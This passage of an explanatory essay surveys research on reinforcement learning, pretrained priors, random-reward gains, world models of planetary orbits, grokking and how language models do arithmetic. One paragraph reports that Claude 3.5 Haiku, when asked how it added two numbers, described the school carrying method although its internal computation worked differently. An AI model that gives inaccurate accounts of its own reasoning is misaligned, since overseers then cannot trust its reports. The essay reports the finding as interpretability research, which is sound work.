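If *A* is 1, this is the ordinary text-prediction loss. A larger *A* raises the answer's probability more, and a negative *A* lowers it. The updated model then writes new answers to other questions, and the cycle repeats.

If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every score equals the mean, so every *A* is zero and the weights stay as they were. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all 16 fail with probability (1 − *p*)^16:

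| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all 16 fail |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |

A model that succeeds 20% of the time learns something from nearly every group of 16 attempts, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts learns from about one group in 625. Larger groups don't help much, since the weaker model would need about 6,900 attempts in a group for an even chance of at least one success.

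Methods that don't compare answers within a group have the same problem. In the simplest case, one adjustable score *z* sets the chance of success through the formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The average reward is then *p*, which rises with *z* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). That rate is 0.16 for the first model in the table and 0.0001 for the last, so the last model's average gradient is 1,600 times weaker. A network with random weights would succeed far less often than either. If it chose evenly among 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular three-token answer about once in 10^15 attempts, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from, even with a clearly defined target.

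Two models with the same average success rate can still learn very different amounts from the same training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OLMo-2, an open language model, saved at different points in its pretraining. Two of the copies initially solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct scores, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. One possible explanation is that their successes were spread differently across the problems, which an average doesn't show. A model that always solves the same 3.5% of the problems and never solves the rest gets only all-right and all-wrong groups, whereas one that solves every problem 3.5% of the time gets a group with both right and wrong answers 43% of the time.

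### Getting the first successes

Engineers usually get past the lack of early successes by having the model imitate good answers first. *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, recommends imitation to get the success rate above zero. After that, it favors learning from the model's own attempts, because a model's strengths differ from a person's. The choice of examples also matters. *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yihang Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on varied, high-quality patterns of reasoning consistently improved later reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic.

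Another solution is a score that distinguishes between failures. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a short passage of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is the change the reasoning makes to the log probability of the actual next token. If the reasoning raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. Two passages hardly ever earn exactly the same reward, so nearly every group contains a signal, even when all its predictions are poor.

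They applied this method to a model with 1.7 billion weights, then gave the model conventional fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It averaged 42.5% on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 39.9% for a copy that had received ordinary further pretraining on the same text. The method reduces the dependence on pretraining but doesn't remove it, because the model must already be able to write reasoning relevant to the text.

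### The case for priors over algorithms

In his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment in which the system practises, and the priors it starts with. He writes that the most important part "might not even be the RL algorithm or environment, but the priors". Researchers had spent decades on algorithms and usually started from scratch. OpenAI then worked on environments, building a standard collection of games and running projects that turned the web into a game. Its systems learned to play the video game Dota and to control a robotic hand, but they never came close to general computer use, and skills from one domain did not carry over to another. Yao thinks the missing piece was language pretraining.

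Yao's early work shows that pretraining was not enough by itself. In 2019, he trained a system based on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to improve at one game and could not transfer what it had learned to the next. He noticed that people choosing a command such as "open chest 3" also reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that one may be in a locked chest. He concluded that a system should be able to write down such thoughts as well as act.

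In the usual theory, adding thoughts to a player's possible actions should make learning harder. Yao imagines two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but only $1,000 if we add 998 empty boxes. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, because there are endlessly many and none directly changes the game. But if a prior from earlier experience leads the player to one of the original two boxes 90% of the time, the choice is worth about $450,000. Yao thinks language pretraining makes useful thoughts likely enough for practice to improve them.

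The essay gives a history rather than a controlled comparison, and models and computing budgets grew enormously over the same years. The calculation for groups of 16 supports part of the claim, since an algorithm that learns only from its own successes can't get far if it has none. But the calculation doesn't show that algorithms are unimportant once successes are common.

### Removing what people already know

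People learn new video games far faster than reinforcement learning algorithms do. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much of this speed comes from prior knowledge. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it to hide particular cues without changing the layout or the shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them only which keyboard keys to use and to finish quickly.

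| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder a different colour | 7.6 | 14.8 |
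| All these object cues hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

Knowing what a key is for saved players time, but more general assumptions saved more. The most harmful single change was hiding which places contained an object worth investigating. Making identical platforms look different was almost as harmful, because players could not apply what they learned about one platform to the next. With all the cues hidden, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the players who gave up were slower than those who finished, the 20-minute figure is too low.

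The altered pictures might simply have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning program. They used a smaller game because the full one was too difficult for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were, or which surfaces could support the figure made no significant difference to the program's performance, since it had no knowledge of things like keys or ladders to begin with. Giving similar things different appearances nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute this increase to the program's convolutional network, whose shared weights build in the prior that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

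People finished the original version of this smaller game in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions, while the program needed about 4 million. Redrawing the game to hide what things were and what they were for doubled the time people took but barely changed the program's time. Even in the hardest version of the main game, people could still use much of what they knew, including that things fall and that the left arrow usually moves a figure left. Reversing the arrow keys alone raised their average time from 1.8 minutes to about 3.

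Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In one game with a robot and a princess, 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What AlphaGo Zero started with

The best-known success of learning from scratch is AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2017. Its predecessor had first learned to imitate human games of Go, but AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and saw no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

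It avoided groups in which every attempt failed because it played against itself. Under the rules it used, a game of Go cannot end in a draw, so every game had a winner, however badly both sides played. Its opponent improved as the network did, which kept the chance of winning near one half.

AlphaGo Zero also had the exact rules, so it could search ahead. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network's current estimates. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The network therefore got a detailed target for each position, instead of only one score for the whole game.

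Finally, AlphaGo Zero's network suited the board. It applied convolutions to a 19-by-19 grid, and training exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important. The "Zero" in the name means that the system learned without human games, but it still relied on prior assumptions. Its success is good evidence that a strong prior need not come from human examples, at least where engineers can supply exact rules, an evenly matched opponent and a suitable architecture.

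In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider learning purely from experience impractical for language models at present, because there are too many possible outputs and a random network would almost never earn a reward. A Go player has at most 362 choices per turn, including passing, whereas a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at each step. They conclude that the useful question is how good the prior has to be.

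### Does practice add skills or bring them out?

If training can only strengthen answers that the model already produces, it may not teach anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives the usual estimate when *c* out of *n* attempts succeed:

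pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 1 of 10 sampled attempts succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in 5 attempts is 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model solves only the first.

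Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

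Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' scores. The researchers read the answers to 25 hard school-mathematics questions that a base model had occasionally solved, and found valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, because code has to pass every test.

Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms. For each one, they measured the gap between the trained model's score with one attempt and the base model's score with 256 attempts. The gap varied only from 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points. This fits Yao's view that the choice of algorithm matters little, though all six were variations on similar ideas. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised scores at every number of attempts, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence of new reasoning patterns.

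Part of Yue and colleagues' result follows from how the method works. At the first step, training can strengthen only an answer the base model has written. But later attempts come from a changed model, so small improvements can combine. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 40% of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 9,500 attempts, and has only a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 80%, the model solves the hard problem in 11% of attempts and almost always solves it at least once in 256. By their measure this would be a new ability, even though the base model could already do every step.

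Shen and colleagues cite Yuan and others, who argued for this kind of combination in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would do the same. Their results therefore apply to the methods and budgets they tested and do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

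### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that a model could improve even when its rewards were random, so that a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to get a positive *A*. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse under random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so any mathematical skill they improve must come from somewhere else, most obviously the starting model.

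Shao's group suggested that clipping caused the gains. Clipping in GRPO limits how far one round of updates can usefully move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the upper limit is 0.012. For one with a probability of 0.9, it is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. Clipping therefore restrains increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, and random rewards can strengthen the model's existing habits. One habit of Qwen2.5-Math is to write its reasoning as program code, and it tends to answer correctly when it does. Other researchers calculate that clipping's effect is too small to explain the gains, and credit the model's overall strength instead.

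The model may also have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model into retrieving stored answers instead of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems the model had not seen in training.

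Some of the improvement may just be a change in format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the result but argues that the prompts used to test the base model did not match those it was trained on, so its initial score was probably too low. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that this model's scores depend strongly on the wording of the prompt. A version of the model that had already been trained to follow instructions gained very little.

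Mao and colleagues found gains on artificially generated problems, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. They took one copy of OLMo-2 from the end of its main pretraining and another after it had trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Both copies then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later copy had written the answers, the earlier copy gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later copy gained 13.7. When the earlier copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points and the later copy gained 4.5. The gains therefore depended on both the quality of the answers and the weights of the model that learned from them.

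Much of the argument relies on the best runs, one of which rose from 13.5% to 80%. The 16 runs in its group gained only 4.5 points on average, so most of the other 15 must have gained little or got worse. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, even if training did not use them. The averages are better evidence of what random rewards typically do.

They also replaced the training questions with meaningless tokens. A later copy of OLMo-2 scored 20.5% on real problems before this training. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction presumably led the model to write in the style of a mathematical solution, and random updates could then happen to strengthen that style. Correct rewards still produced larger gains than random ones on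 MATH-500, and were the only reliable kind on problems the model had not memorised.

### Practice after different amounts of pretraining

Commercial language models are pretrained on so much data that it is hard to tell what they could already do before practice. Shen and colleagues used chess because they could control the whole process. They pretrained networks with 5 million to a billion weights on records of human games, then fine-tuned each network to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained each network on chess puzzles, giving it a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was correct.

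The loss on human games after pretraining predicted performance on the puzzles after reinforcement learning. The two rankings matched more closely as the networks practised more, with the correlation rising from 0.93 to 0.99 in size. Networks that had trained on more games also improved faster. The researchers summarise both findings in one formula:

score = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*₀)

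Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of weights, *T* the number of pretraining tokens, *C* the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and *C*₀ a fixed reference amount of that computation. *f* gives the score at *C*₀, and *g* gives the points added each time *C* grows tenfold. The formula applies only while the score is rising steadily, since no score can exceed 100%.

Reinforcement learning was still useful after better pretraining. When the total training budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it on pretraining, because reinforcement learning from a weak starting model achieved little. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the network with 20 million weights. A shorter test on mathematics, using a billion-weight language model saved at 14 points during its pretraining, showed a similar pattern.

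Shen and colleagues also measured how practice changed the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the network's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves more often there, which helps explain why success within 16 attempts hardly improved for the larger networks.

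These discoveries conflict less with Yue and colleagues' results than it seems. A move with a probability of 1% rarely appears in ordinary play, but it has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts. One group would call it a skill the network already had, and the other a move that practice made more common. But a solution that needs three such moves would appear only once in a million attempts, so making each move common could still let the network solve a puzzle it would almost never have solved before.

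The training a model gets just before reinforcement learning also affects how it learns to meet a checkable target. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights on several kinds of chess data. When they fine-tuned it to directly name the best move, it played best after reinforcement learning, but its written reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, steadier training and reasoning that matched the moves.

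### A test with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, resembles Dubey and colleagues' experiment. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score at release, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

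GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another on the same day in September, according to the foundation's post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, sends back its moves and manages the record of the game so far. The foundation uses the standard harness for comparisons because it is the same for every company's model. The other harness included features that OpenAI had designed for managing a long record. The 37-point difference therefore came from the software around the model, not from a better prior in its weights.

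The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% doesn't isolate the effect of priors either. The models came from different companies and differed in pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation they used while playing. Any of these differences could have raised the scores, as could practice on similar games. To separate these causes, researchers could test one model with and without familiar cues, as Dubey and colleagues did with people, or compare models that differ only in their pretraining, as Shen and colleagues did in chess.

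## Whether a network that hits the target has learned the rule

A test score also doesn't show how a network arrives at its answers. The network may use one compact procedure that works for every input, or combine many heuristics that each work for some inputs. Both kinds of network can score equally well on a test but perform differently on unusual inputs or new tasks.

### A dispute about English verbs

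In the 1980s, psychologists and linguists argued about whether a network trained to form the English past tense had learned the rule. Most English verbs add *-ed*, but fewer than 200, such as "go" and "sing", do not. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network with one layer of weights to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. It learned most of 420 verbs, regular and irregular. For a time, it added *-ed* to irregular verbs it had previously got right, as small children do. Nobody had given it the *-ed* rule and no weight represented it, so Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that people might not need such a rule either.

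Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that people do have the rule and memorise only the exceptions. An English speaker can add *-ed* to any new verb, but the network, when tested on verbs it had not been trained on, gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Pinker and Prince also blamed the childlike errors on the training schedule. The network started with ten verbs, mostly irregular, and then received 410 more at once, mostly regular, a sudden change that children don't experience.

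Behaviour has since become a weaker guide to whether a network has learned a rule. Griffiths and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that occurred in no training sentence. They argue that modern networks now match people on much of the behaviour that once counted as evidence for rules in the mind. Among other things, they recommend studying what happens inside the networks.

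### A network trained on planetary orbits

Planets make a cleaner test than verbs, because physicists know the law that generates the data. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict its position very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

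*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *G* is a constant. The same law covers falling objects and tides, about which Kepler's ellipses tell us nothing.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the size of a small GPT-2, to predict the next position.

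The network's predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays put.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then used what they call an inductive bias probe to examine how the network learned new tasks. What a learner infers from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. If the network has organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's quantities, a few examples of something that depends on those quantities should be enough for it to extend the pattern correctly.

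A simpler case from the same paper illustrates the test. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves right, moves left or stays. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. A network first trains on many such sequences by predicting the next move. The researchers then give every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, and have it label others. They repeat this with 100 random sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained network each time.

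A network that tracks position should always give the same label to sequences that end in the same place, and its labels for sequences that end in different places should match only by chance. Vafa and colleagues score each property on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer's preferred next move was always legal, yet it scored only 0.48 on the first property and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A running summary suits this task because the walker's position is a summary of the moves so far.

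For orbits, the state consists of the masses of the planet and the sun, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were weighted sums of these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. They then checked whether each copy made similar predictions for orbits in similar states, as a reference model given the true state did. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

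### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested the force directly. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. They ran the search on five random samples, which they called galaxies. Two of the formulas it found were

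*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

The other three made no more physical sense. As a check, the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that averages the two known examples closest in true state. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

The paper concludes that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, and that it relies on heuristics specific to each task. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they appear to be. According to the paper's description of the procedure, all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If that function has no short formula, the search still returns the best short fit it can find, which can differ from sample to sample. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the force predictions did not come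 from a compact law, but not that the network contained five laws.

Another possible objection is that positions alone cannot reveal how strong the force on a planet is, because the planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and again the formula was wrong.

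In a smaller test, three leading language models of 2025 received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor, even though text about Newton's law is common on the internet. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the models would have had to infer this.

### Three changed assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) thought the fault lay in assumptions built into the training setup, and changed three of them.

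Liu and colleagues began with the bins, each of which has its own list of adjustable numbers. These start out random, so at first the network treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. It has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa's group had published and looked for the linear formula that best recovered a bin's true coordinate from its numbers. The best fit accounted for 86% of the variation in the coordinates (*R*² = 0.86). When they redrew a circular orbit using coordinates recovered this way, it broke up into four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map can hardly work out the distances on which the force depends.

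More training data improves the map, but finer bins need more of it. In experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa's group had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attributed this to accumulating errors. Each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and after a few dozen steps the simulated planet might fall into the sun or fly off into space. Liu's group therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network had to learn to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

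These two changes did not produce Newton's law. The last change was to the window, the number of past positions the network can use. The researchers tested networks with different windows by linear probing, which looks for a linear formula that estimates a quantity from the network's internal values. The table gives approximate *R*² values from the best layer.

| Quantity | Window of 100 positions | Window of 2 positions |
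|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.998 | 0.9 |

Windows between these lengths gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues infer that the long-window network fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along it, while the short-window network computes the force at the current position. Both the ellipse and the force can be partly read from either network, but the probe left about 100 times less of the variation in the force unexplained with the short window.

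The long-window network also uses a compact procedure, fitting an ellipse, rather than a collection of heuristics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Kepler himself gained understanding from the ellipse, because a compact geometric model let him derive the recorded positions in the sky. The network's procedure works only for a body orbiting a single sun.

### Does the window give away the answer?

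The short window supplies part of Newton's theory, and an example shows how much. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where *G* times the sun's mass is also 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without any force, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). It actually moves to (0.980, 0.199). The difference is (−0.040, 0), and dividing by the square of the time step, 0.04, gives (−1, 0). This is the force per unit of mass, with a strength of 1 and pointing at the sun. In general,

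next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × force per unit of mass

The approximation is worse where the planet moves fast. But a network that sees only two positions cannot predict accurately any other way, so it must compute the last term in some form. A linear probe can then recover the force by combining positions. Much of the *R*² of 0.999 therefore follows from the short window and the accuracy of the predictions. A network with a long window could do the same calculation, but it could also fit an ellipse instead.

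The network has to learn from the orbits that the force points at the sun and falls with the square of the distance, because the window contains neither fact. *From Kepler to Newton* says, in the summary for its conference version, that such biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". That is a fair description of what the window contains.

Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation requires only the present position and velocity. Networks with longer windows predicted orbits more accurately, probably because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who knew no physics and chose the window by its prediction error would have picked a long one and ended up with a network that fitted ellipses. The target alone did not favour Newton's solution, so people had to supply the preference for it.

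Networks can find other regularities of orbits without a short window. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network that received positions and velocities but no physical labels. The frequencies in its internal values fell with the size of the orbit as Kepler's third law requires. The fitted exponent was −1.4991, compared with the law's −1.5. This relation describes orbits but is not a law of force.

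Liu and colleagues used simpler data than Vafa's group did, with a fixed sun, the same pull in every system and a single time step. They also probed the network's internal values instead of fine-tuning it on new tasks. Their results therefore do not show that the short-window network would pass the inductive bias probe. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned Newton's law could cope with situations unlike any in its training data.

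Christou, Kar and colleagues came closer to combining the two approaches in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026). They kept the bins, changed other assumptions and then fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match. A plain network averaged 0.34. A network that predicted movement relative to the star, and also learned to predict how its own internal values would change from one moment to the next, averaged 0.54, the same score that a constant error of 57 degrees would give. This is still poor, because the input contained the positions of both the planet and the star, and the force points from one to the other.

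The network that was best at finding forces was also not the best at forecasting ordinary orbits. The force results are tentative because they come from a single pretraining run, but they are consistent with Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that good forecasts do not guarantee that a network has learned the forces.

### An exact procedure for modular addition

In at least one case, researchers have found a compact procedure inside a trained network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap round after 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call such late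 generalization grokking.

The network adds numbers by rotation, much as a clock adds hours. It converts each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The middle of the network then combines the angles for *a* and *b* by the school identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, each possible answer *c* receives a score:

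score(*c*) = the sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The network uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which correspond to five clocks that turn at different speeds. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, which gives every cosine a value of 1 and, with equal weights, a total of 5. The clock with *k* = 14 is not enough on its own, because it gives the wrong answer 15 a score of 0.998. Adding the scores from the other four clocks brings the total for 15 to only 1.40.

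To check that the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of it. They found simple formulas for 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer, and replacing the units' real values with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the final scores cut the loss by 70%. Removing from the middle layer's output the directions that carry those frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The network therefore depends on the procedure, and most of the rest only adds error.

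Knowing the procedure also let the researchers follow its development. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, accuracy on new pairs barely moved, but a version of the network restricted to the five frequencies steadily improved. The network then lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Weight decay, which favours small weights, appears to have driven the change, because the rotation procedure fits the training pairs as well as memorising does but needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never generalised.

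This network was tiny, but taking it apart still required a great deal of manual work and the right mathematics. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a method with no clear structure until they were analysed using a kind of frequency suited to multiplication. The networks convert multiplication into addition. If numbers wrap round to 0 after 6, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers who find no clear structure in a network may therefore have analysed a compact procedure with the wrong mathematics.

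Even for addition, researchers disagreed about what counts as the same procedure. Some networks average the two points on the clock face instead of adding the angles, and a single network can do both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of one method. Each group of units narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on one clock, and together the groups leave only one number. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

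### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and their methods are less tidy. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another set computed the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

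When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It probably picked up that explanation from its training text, and the explanation was no better a guide to the real process than a ten-year-old's account of how to read a 9. But Anthropic's tracing works on a substitute network that only approximates the original, and the researchers found it illuminating for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

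Other results are mixed. Yaniv Nikankin and others concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three medium-sized language models represent numbers partly as angles and add them by rotation, like the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed.

The distinction between heuristics and a compact procedure is less sharp here than in the verb dispute. An estimate and a last digit are each partial methods, but together they give the exact sum of any two two-digit numbers if the estimate is close enough. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition similarly, as the overlap of several rough answers. The important difference is how long the numbers can be. With ten-digit numbers, a rough estimate and the last digit leave the middle digits undetermined, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length.

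### What each method can establish

Research on the board game Othello shows how the methods can seem to contradict each other. Researchers trained transformers on lists of moves, without showing them a board, and then used probes to recover which squares held which pieces. Vafa and colleagues note that the results depended on whether the researchers labelled the pieces as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a particular form, but not that the network uses it.

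In the extrapolation test, Vafa and colleagues gave boards random labels, as they had done with the walker's positions. Their transformer nearly always proposed legal moves. But it was no better than an untrained transformer at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This makes sense, because its target was to predict moves, and such boards are interchangeable for that purpose.

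But the same pretrained transformer had learned a lot about the board. After fine-tuning to judge whether black or white had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from random weights. An extrapolation test therefore shows how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task, which someone who wants to reuse it needs to know. A failure does not prove that the network lacks the knowledge, since fine-tuning on 100 examples may not be enough for the network to use it.

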